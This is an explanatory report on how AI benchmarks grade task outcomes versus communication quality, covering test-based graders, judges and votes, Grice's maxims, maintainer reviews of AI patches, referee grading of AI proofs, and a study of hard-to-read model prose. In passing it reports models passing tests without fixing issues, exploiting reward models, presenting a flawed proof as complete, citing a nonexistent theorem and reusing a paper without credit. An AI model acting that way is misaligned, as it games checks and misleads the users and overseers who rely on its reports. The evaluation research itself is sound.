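# Evaluating how well AI models explain and communicate, alongside whether they get the task right

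## What counts as the outcome of a task, and what counts as communicating it well?

People use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to solve mathematics problems, repair software, answer medical questions and handle customers' requests. Researchers test how good a model is with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these tasks produce both a result, such as a number, a working program or a changed booking, and text that a person reads about it, such as a worked solution or a conversation with the customer. Most benchmarks score the result. The text is harder to score, and it may not be possible to score it without also considering the result.

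Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish the outcome of a task from what a model says about it. An agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) may end by writing that it has booked the flight. That statement is part of the transcript, the full record of the attempt. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In this report, "task outcome" has a slightly wider meaning and covers any result that a grader can check without reading the explanation, including the final answer to a mathematics question. Outcome-only grading is scoring based only on this result.

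### How an outcome grader works

The simplest graders compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics. One of its benchmarks, ArXivMath, takes questions from recent papers and keeps only those with a unique final answer. At first, a program compared the answers using algebra software, which accepted equivalent ways of writing the same answer. As the questions got harder, the program needed increasing manual correction, and since August 2026 a language model has made the comparison instead. On the older questions, its verdicts agreed with the known labels for 99.65% of responses. Both methods grade only the outcome, because they compare the final answer with the reference without assessing the model's reasoning.

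Software is usually graded with unit tests, short programs that run the code and check its behaviour. *SWE-bench* (2023) applies them to real bug reports and requests filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model writes a patch, which must pass two groups of tests. "Fail to pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, which shows that the patch resolves the issue. "Pass to pass" tests passed before the patch and should still pass, which shows that it has not broken anything they cover. The model's explanation of its change does not affect the score.

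An end-state check suits tasks where the agent acts on the world. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in conversations with a language model that plays the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know what each would save. Under the shop's rules and her instructions, the only correct outcome is to return the bottle and change nothing else in the database. The grader compares the final database with that outcome, then searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The task scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The search barely tests communication, because the figures count wherever they appear in the messages and however badly the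 agent explains them.

Such graders are popular for practical reasons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, attribute the dominance of fixed tests with known answers partly to their low cost and reproducibility. The results also leave little to argue about. Much of the work moves to preparing the tasks. Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected every task with few or no successes, to find instructions that allowed more than one ending.

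A check that is hard to dispute can still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a SWE-bench case in which an incorrect patch passed because the tests covered missing data only where both variables lacked values. It also cites an earlier finding that agents can pass without addressing the issue on 5.3% of tasks in the benchmark's Verified subset and 7.7% in its Lite subset. Yao and colleagues concede that a full score on their test may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, since the agent could return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy requires. A check can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected outcome did.

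### From grading to training

Outcome graders also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks where each attempt ended up, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains its appeal: for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective. Leaving out some notation, the training maximises

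average of verify(response, reference answer) − β × (divergence from a reference model)

The verify term is the outcome grade. The other term keeps the model close to a fixed reference model, usually the version from before this training, and β sets how strongly. Neither term measures whether a reader can follow the response. A clear response and an unreadable one earn the same reward from the grader if they reach the same answer.

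*The Hitchhiker's Guide* says the only failure mode of this method is that a model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct. That is true if only correctness matters, but a correct solution that its user cannot follow is also a failure, and the check cannot detect it.

Some developers reward the steps as well as the result. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which give a single number for the whole attempt, with process rewards, which score each intermediate step. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model being trained can learn to exploit. They also don't measure communication, because a step can be sound and useful for reaching the answer but written in a way no student could follow.

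### Judges, rubrics and votes

When a program can't grade a response, a reader has to, and that reader is often an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use one. The judge can pick the better of two responses, score one response on a numerical scale, or go through a rubric, a written list of criteria, and answer yes or no to each. With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and the criteria can differ from task to task.

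*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows how a rubric becomes a training reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for desirable features and negative for faults. The judge returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, and a formula turns the weighted verdicts into one number. For example, a rubric for a parent's question about a feverish child might assign weights of +5 to naming the signs that call for a doctor, +2 to using words a parent would know, and −6 to suggesting aspirin. The total combines correctness and communication, so nobody can tell from it alone which of them a response lacked.

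Human readers find it hard to apply a common scale. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for Chatbot Arena, a public website, because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one rubric. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

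P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters, so adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. Models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning a vote against each other. Published leaderboards usually spread ratings over a wider scale, as chess does. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning a given vote, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. The votes don't include reasons. A voter may have preferred a response because it was right or because it was tidier, and a rating built from such votes cannot separate the two.

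### The parts of communicative quality

Communicative quality is how well a text or conversation gives its intended reader what they need to understand, check or act on the work. It has several parts, and the same text or conversation can be good in some and poor in others.

- Clarity: the reader can follow each statement and see how one leads to the next.
- Concision: the text does not bury what matters. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) points to models' habit of wordy answers that give an impression of expertise.
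- Completeness for the reader: nothing is missing that this person needs for the next step. An accurate medical answer can fail here by omitting a risk or the point at which to seek help.
- Fit to the reader's knowledge. Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and 500 dollars each to write a post for the MathArena blog. Two of them, Sol and Astra, wrote technically strong posts that a general audience could not have followed.
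- Candour about uncertainty: the text shows which claims are firm and which are guesses. On the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, GPT-6.1 Sol presented every one of its incorrect answers as a guess. An outcome grader gives a labelled guess and a confident error the same zero, but a mathematician would treat them very differently.
- Conduct over several turns: asking for missing information, confirming before an irreversible step, remembering what the user has already explained.

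Existing tests group these parts differently. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, sorts its rubric criteria under five headings: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Communication quality covers clear presentation and a suitable technical level, while signalling uncertainty falls under accuracy and asking clarifying questions falls under context awareness. A model's "communication" score on such a test therefore covers only some of the parts above, and scores with the same label on two benchmarks may measure different things.

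### Convincing, faithful and checkable explanations

An explanation can also be good in largely unrelated ways. Suppose someone wants to know whether 8051 is prime.

A model might reply that the number is prime because it is odd, its digits add up to 14 (so 3 does not divide it) and it does not end in 5. This looks like a proof to a hurried reader, but the conclusion is false. The reply has plausibility, meaning that it looks convincing whether or not it is true.

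Suppose instead that the model gets the right answer by running a factoring program, then writes that it tried each prime number in turn. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did or relied on, so this one is unfaithful even though the answer is correct.

A model asked to factor 8051 might write only that 8051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can check this in a minute by multiplying the two numbers. Checkability, also called legibility, is the degree to which a reader with limited ability can accept correct work and reject incorrect work by reading it. Researchers have defined it formally, but this example shows the main idea. The answer doesn't show how the model found the factors, and the reader doesn't need to know that to check it.

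Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They add that human ratings measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

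Measuring whether users perform better doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon perform better because the highlights would help them tell when the model was right, but the highlights would never show what the model had used. The example is extreme, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Four years later, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) still found that most evaluations of language models' self-explanations concentrated on plausibility.

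### Grice's maxims

The best-known account of good communication is older than any of these systems. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversation is normally a cooperative activity with some shared purpose. Speakers are expected to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage, and four groups of maxims spell out how:

- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so.
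- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be perspicuous. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice illustrates his conversational maxims with examples of practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six, and a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.

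Grice's maxim of quantity covers concision and completeness, and his maxim of manner covers clarity. His maxim of quality makes it harder to score communication separately from correctness, because it concerns truth. On Grice's account, a false answer is defective as communication, however well written it is. He wondered whether quality belonged on the list at all, since the other maxims seem to apply only once it is satisfied. Stokke's *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation* disputes that priority. In Stokke's example, Louise asks Thelma whether she is fit to drive, and Thelma replies that she hasn't been drinking. Louise knows this is a lie, yet she still understands Thelma to mean that she can drive. The example shows that the maxim of relevance can operate without truthfulness, but not that the reply served Louise well.

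Following Grice's maxim of Quality is also not quite the same as getting a correct outcome. The maxim's main rule is to try to say what is true, and its two specific rules are not to say what you believe is false and not to say what you lack adequate evidence for. A lucky guess presented as knowledge breaks the evidence rule even when the guess is right, but an answer matcher would give it full marks. A speaker who has good evidence but turns out to be mistaken has followed both specific rules and scores zero.

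Researchers who apply the maxims to AI have handled this problem in different ways. *Language Models in Dialogue* keeps truthfulness within quality and adds two maxims, benevolence and transparency, arguing that Grice had conversations between equals in mind. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses an AI judge to mark each response on all four maxims but leaves out factual correctness, so the judge marks quality by whether a response appears genuine and reliable. This makes the maxims usable where nobody knows the right answer, but it replaces truth with something close to plausibility, so a convincing mistake can get a high mark for quality.

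### Four responses to one problem

Both kinds of score apply to the following example. A shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. A shop assistant who has forgotten most school algebra asks how the final price compares with the original. The correct answer is that it is 4% lower.

| Response | Text | Outcome-only grade |
|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | It ends 4% lower. Start from 100: the rise makes it 120. The cut is 20% of 120, which is 24, and that leaves 96. | 1 |
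| Right and opaque | Composing the factors, (1 + δ)(1 − δ) = 1 − δ², so at δ = 1/5 the net change is −4%. | 1 |
| Wrong and clear | It ends where it began. Start from 100: the rise adds 20 and the cut takes 20 off, so you are back at 100. | 0 |
| Wrong and opaque | The perturbations have equal magnitude and opposite sign, so the net displacement vanishes and the change is 0%. | 0 |

Outcome-only grading gives the responses 1, 1, 0, 0, so the two correct ones score the same even though the algebra is much less useful to the assistant. She has the right number but must take it on trust, and to her the right and opaque response looks much like the wrong and opaque one. She also can't apply the reasoning to the next case. For example, a price that rises by 25% and then falls by 20% returns exactly to where it began (100, 125, 100), and someone who had followed the version with 120 and 24 could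 work that out. The algebra would be the better answer for a mathematician because it is shorter and more general, so whether a response is opaque depends on both the response and its reader.

Both wrong responses score zero, but the clear one is likely to do more harm because the assistant can follow it, it matches a common intuition, and it gives her a rule she can use again. If she applied that rule to a 50% rise followed by a 50% cut, she would miss the loss of a quarter of the price. A rater who marked only clarity would give this response full marks, though one who used all of Grice's maxims would have to mark it down. Its clarity also makes the error easier to find, since anyone who asks what the second 20% is 20% of will see it, whereas the assistant could not have found the error in the response about perturbations.

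## What do benchmarks miss when they grade only the outcome?

Experts can find what an outcome grader misses by reading work that has already passed it. Researchers have done this for software, where tests usually decide the score. Mathematicians have done something similar for research proofs, which have no final answer to match, so someone has to read them to grade them. In both fields, the experts objected to work that was correct. They also found many ordinary mistakes, and only some of their objections were about communication.

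### Eighteen software tasks

For its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 requests for fixes or features from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each request, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests that the original developers had written. METR ran those tests on the agent's submissions, then reviewed a sample by hand to judge whether the project could merge each one into its main code without substantial extra work.

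The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. Reviewers read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of failure they looked for.

| Kind of failure | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
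| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose, brittle or hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns. In the other four rows, the submissions that passed did about as badly as those that failed, so in this sample the test results gave little information about documentation or readability. But the last column covers only four submissions, so a single submission can shift a figure there by 25 points.

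Documentation and readability are matters of communication. Missing tests are partly a communication problem too, because a developer who can rerun a good test doesn't have to take the change on trust. Formatting is more a matter of tidiness. None of these faults was hard to fix. METR estimated that a submission that had passed needed an average of 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. That is a rough estimate by METR's staff, who don't maintain the projects. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software.

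### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Five models had written the patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened version of the bug-fixing benchmark. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which were included to check whether the tests were too strict. The tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of the 27 issues those 31 patches addressed.

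The conditions favoured the models in some ways. METR removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that the 2025 reviewers had found in all four submissions that passed.

Maintainers can also reject a good patch, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects really had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the realistic ceiling:

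adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches the maintainers accept ÷ 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore scores 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the models' pass rates need no adjustment. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction the gap was 34.9 points, so nearly 11 points of it came from the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency rather than the models' work. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. However, reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted gap too large.

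The study does not isolate how much of the 24 points is about communication. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Two of the reasons, failures of the core functionality and damage to other code, are plain defects that better tests could have caught. The third, code quality, covers both verbose code, which is hard to read, and code that ignores the project's conventions, so communication accounts for some of the code quality rejections. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more failures of the core functionality among its passing patches. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. Neither study graded what the agent told its user about the work, and such reports can mislead even when the code is sound.

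METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. METR also expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The study measures how much a benchmark score overstates the share of patches that maintainers would accept on first review.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The closest equivalent for current models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the original version, for which more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change stays within its scope. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October,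 has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails a "blocking" criterion; otherwise it receives a weighted total. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

These figures are not acceptance rates, and they include marks lost for incorrect code. FrontierCode also doesn't compare test results with maintainers' verdicts on the same patches, so it cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed. It does show that, on hard tasks, the best models of autumn 2026 still fell well short of what maintainers want. Outside software, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

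Reviewers seem to want more than passing tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed them on how willing they would be to accept a change without requesting further explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. They were reluctant when a person had written the change, and more so when an AI had. The difference was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without altering its behaviour. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher, compared with 81 and 39 for added tests. One possible reason is that tests can show that a refactor broke nothing, but not that it made the code easier to work with, which is usually its purpose. However, the survey measured attitudes towards AI authorship, not reactions to good or bad explanations.

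Code's readability to people would matter less if they stopped reviewing it, but high test scores alone can't show that review has become unnecessary. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already replace human inspection. The most direct evidence it cites is the rise in SWE-bench scores, to more than 70% on the Verified subset by late 2025. When METR compared the same kind of score with maintainers' decisions, it found that maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also considered whether documentation and tidy code will matter less to AI developers, which have better short-term memory than people, but thought this somewhat unlikely because both help as projects grow.

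### Research proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was not formally graded. For the second, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Together they produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault lost one.

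Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees to a solution. They gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. There were four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are small errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: a flaw needs significant work. If a solution had a mathematical gap, the referee chose between minor and major by asking whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to check the correction.
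- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

In their final verdicts, the editors judged 5 solutions flawless, requested minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Most of the rejected solutions had serious mathematical gaps or errors, proved something other than what the problem asked for, or were openly incomplete.

The grades contain little information about writing quality. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to give a comprehensible, correct solution at least minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. The UCLA system's solution to Problem 7, in topology, was correct but far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The reviewers agreed that it would not meet publication standards, but it still received minor revisions. Two solutions to Problem 6, in lattice theory, were graded flawless even though one referee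 found that ChatGPT's followed the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", and another found the UCLA system's hard to check line by line.

The referees' most common complaint about the writing was that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution to Problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was generally clear and covered easy material at length, but at the crucial step it had only a vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments that did not suffice, and irrelevant citations.

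This complaint is about both communication and correctness. If an omitted step is true and an expert can supply it, the omission only takes up the reader's time, but if nobody can supply it, there is no proof. The reader can't tell which is the case without doing the difficult part of the mathematics. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that mathematicians took hours to decipher some correct solutions, and Abouzaid described the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings.

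Missing attributions were the other frequent problem. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already answered in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. The Zurich and Aarhus system, ProofCouncil, followed his paper line by line in places and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected a human's paper at once for this. The solution was graded as needing minor revisions because the mathematics was right. Poor citation deprives the original author of credit and makes a proof harder to check. In its solution to Problem 9, ProofCouncil described results from recent papers as "standard" and did not cite them in the text, which made them harder for the referees to verify. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent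 to the one it was supposed to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

### Separate scores in the third batch

The organisers changed the grading for the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved 9 of the 10 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 7. Two other harnesses solved 4 and 3, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

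The scores for citations and exposition were lower. First Proof (2026) reports that the referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Only one of its solutions fell short on correctness, so some of the badly written ones must have been correct, and a grader that checked only the outcome would have given them full marks.

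### The case for grading only the outcome

These findings leave intact much of the case for outcome-only grading, which rests partly on objectivity. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged, whereas tests normally give the same patch the same result every time. Human approval also doesn't guarantee that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written performance fixes that projects had merged and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse.

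A benchmark can give the same wrong verdict every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mentioned, so they fail good work. Others check too little and pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired it, after experts audited every task. Objective grading therefore still depends on experts, but they read each task once instead of reading every response.

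In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete certificates for 42% of them in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. A certificate shows that the formal statement is true, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. When the paper was written, a few days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. A mathematician also needs more than the certificate to learn why a result holds.

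A second argument for grading only the outcome is that it saves money and experts' time, and for some uses this argument is decisive. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems of First Proof's second batch cost $117, while grading the 39 solutions took thirty experts two days. No developer could arrange that for every new version of a model, let alone every attempt during training. However, some of the work that outcome-only grading avoids falls to users later, as with the 26 minutes of repairs in METR's first study.

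METR's second study is evidence that better problem-solvers don't always write better, so a benchmark may need to measure communication even if it only has to rank models. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing patches from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models did almost equally well on the tests. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

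The best argument for grading only the outcome is that it doesn't reward fluent errors. ChatGPT presented its solution to Problem 5, about random processes, as a complete proof, but it misquoted a theorem at the decisive point, treating something that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. A grader that gave marks for clear writing could easily have rewarded this solution, or the clearly written solution to Problem 8 that lacked its main step, though both deserved rejection. This is a good reason to give no credit for communication until the work is correct, roughly as FrontierCode's blocking criteria do, but not a reason to treat all correct work as equal.

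Pass-or-fail grading also treats all incorrect work the same. The Princeton system openly acknowledged the large gaps in its solution to Problem 5, but the solution was rejected just as ChatGPT's false claim of a complete proof was. The third batch addressed this by allowing negative scores for wrong answers. Siege, a harness that Anthropic supplied for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit anything on five problems and scored zero on each, so it scored higher by recognising that it had no proof than it would have by submitting a confident error. This rule rewards one part of candour without requiring anyone to grade the prose.

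## Does training on outcomes alone make models harder to understand?

Outcome rewards don't measure readability, so training on them alone could let a model's writing get worse. In a 2024 experiment, training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. Such training might also do no harm, because a model first learns to write from human text and could keep writing the same way.

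Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that current models overuse constructions known to slow human readers. They attribute this to training that rewards right answers and to limits on how much text a model can work with, which together favour packing more information into fewer words, whether or not a person can easily understand the result. Their evidence for the overuse is stronger than their evidence for the cause.

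### Six features that slow readers

Clark and colleagues counted only features that psycholinguists, who study how people process language, had already linked to reading difficulty. The examples below come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | People take longer over words they could not predict |
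| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you…" | The reader must remember "guitar" for eight words before reaching its verb |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, which reverses the usual English order |
| Stacked nouns (three or more) | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
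| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun and have to reinterpret it |
| Inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one | "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions" | Readers use the kind of subject as a clue to the sentence's structure |

Many of these constructions save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and saying a flaw "bites" is shorter than saying it "causes an issue". Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that models are under pressure to write densely.

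They measured rare wording by counting adjacent word pairs that never occur in a reference collection of human text, and by calculating perplexity, which is higher when a simple statistical model is worse at predicting each word from the two before it. Long sentences tend to have longer dependencies, so they adjusted the dependency measure to a common mix of sentence lengths and dropped sentences of more than 30 words. To identify nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects, they used a grammar program to find candidates and an automated classifier to accept or reject them.

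The counts include many harmless phrases, such as "the job you hate" and "mirrors", which is listed as a noun used as a verb in a sentence about a process that mirrors real-world challenges. A text with a high count therefore has many constructions of kinds that can confuse readers, but it may not have confused anyone.

The study did not test readers, so it cannot show how much harder the texts were to understand. Surface measures are an imperfect substitute. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 popular readability measures with human ratings on five sets of English texts. The best measure, a count of difficult words, had rank correlations with the ratings that ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People's ratings also depended on the topic, the depth of detail and the use of examples. These readability measures are cruder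 than the grammatical features above, but perplexity has a known weakness too. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) points out that texts simplified to a restricted vocabulary can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose.

Difficulty also depends on what the reader is used to. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of coding agents, which uses expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Deng says people who have spent little time with such agents find it surprisingly hard to understand, but those who know the style can understand it immediately. A comprehension test would have to include both kinds of reader.

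### Comparison with human writing

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine are at or near the frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models at different stages of training. Llama 3.1 has a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruct version, which was trained to answer requests. Olmo 3 has both versions and a third, Think, which reasons at length before it answers.

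Twelve of the models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40. The nine larger models also searched five software projects for bugs, fixed what they found and answered questions about the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in both settings. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total. The analysis of the coding sessions covered only the last thing a model wrote in reply to each message and left out the notes that agents write between steps.

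Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat responses with film and television subtitles, their coding responses with posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students on the same seven assignments. All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs, and more rare wording, than the human writers. Most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in chat, more object relatives without "that".

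The two findings that hold for all nine models, on rare word pairs and inanimate subjects, come only from the essays. In chat and coding, the human texts were used to decide which word pairs were rare, so they could not also be the comparison, and nobody scored them for inanimate subjects. On these two features, the models are therefore compared only with students aged roughly 11 to 18, and an adult columnist might also use rarer phrases and more metaphor than those students. The students' spelling mistakes were left in, which should have raised their count of rare word pairs, but the models still had more. The chat comparison has a different problem because its human texts are film subtitles, which record speech. Written advice about renting or buying a home would probably have longer dependencies than film dialogue, whoever wrote it.

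### Round-trip translation

To control for these differences in subject and genre, Clark and colleagues also compared each reply with a paraphrase. They used a translation model, NLLB-200, to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps the content roughly the same. For example, if "calendar it" comes back as "put it on your calendar", a more ordinary phrasing was available. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model that wrote the reply used it more than the content required.

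In all three settings, replies from almost all the larger models had more rare word pairs and higher perplexity than their paraphrases. They usually had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more object relative clauses without "that". They had fewer object relative clauses with "that", which suggests that the models tend to leave the word out when it is optional.

In chat and coding, the replies also tended to have longer dependencies and more stacked nouns than the paraphrases. The effects were smaller overall in the essays. Their dependencies stayed the same or got slightly longer after translation, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges create more need for compression than a single prompt does.

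Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. A novelist's prose would probably lose rare word pairs too, so a drop does not by itself show that a text was needlessly difficult. Translating the students' essays in the same way would have shown how large a drop to expect from human writing, but Clark and colleagues report no such test. They repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation model, but for these repeats they give figures only for the length of the replies.

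The small models partly fill this gap. Translation changed the rare-wording measures little or not at all in essays by base models, which are trained to continue human text. So the translator's habits alone cannot explain why the larger models' text changed more.

### Differences between models

Within the Olmo family, the effect of translation on rare wording was larger in the instruct model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model, Olmo Think. Olmo Think has only 7 billion parameters, but its effects were as large as those in the frontier models. Both Llama models are slightly larger and showed little or no effect, so size is an unlikely explanation. Training to answer requests is also unlikely to explain the effect, since Llama's instruct model had that training too. The pattern fits the idea that training for reasoning makes a model's wording less ordinary.

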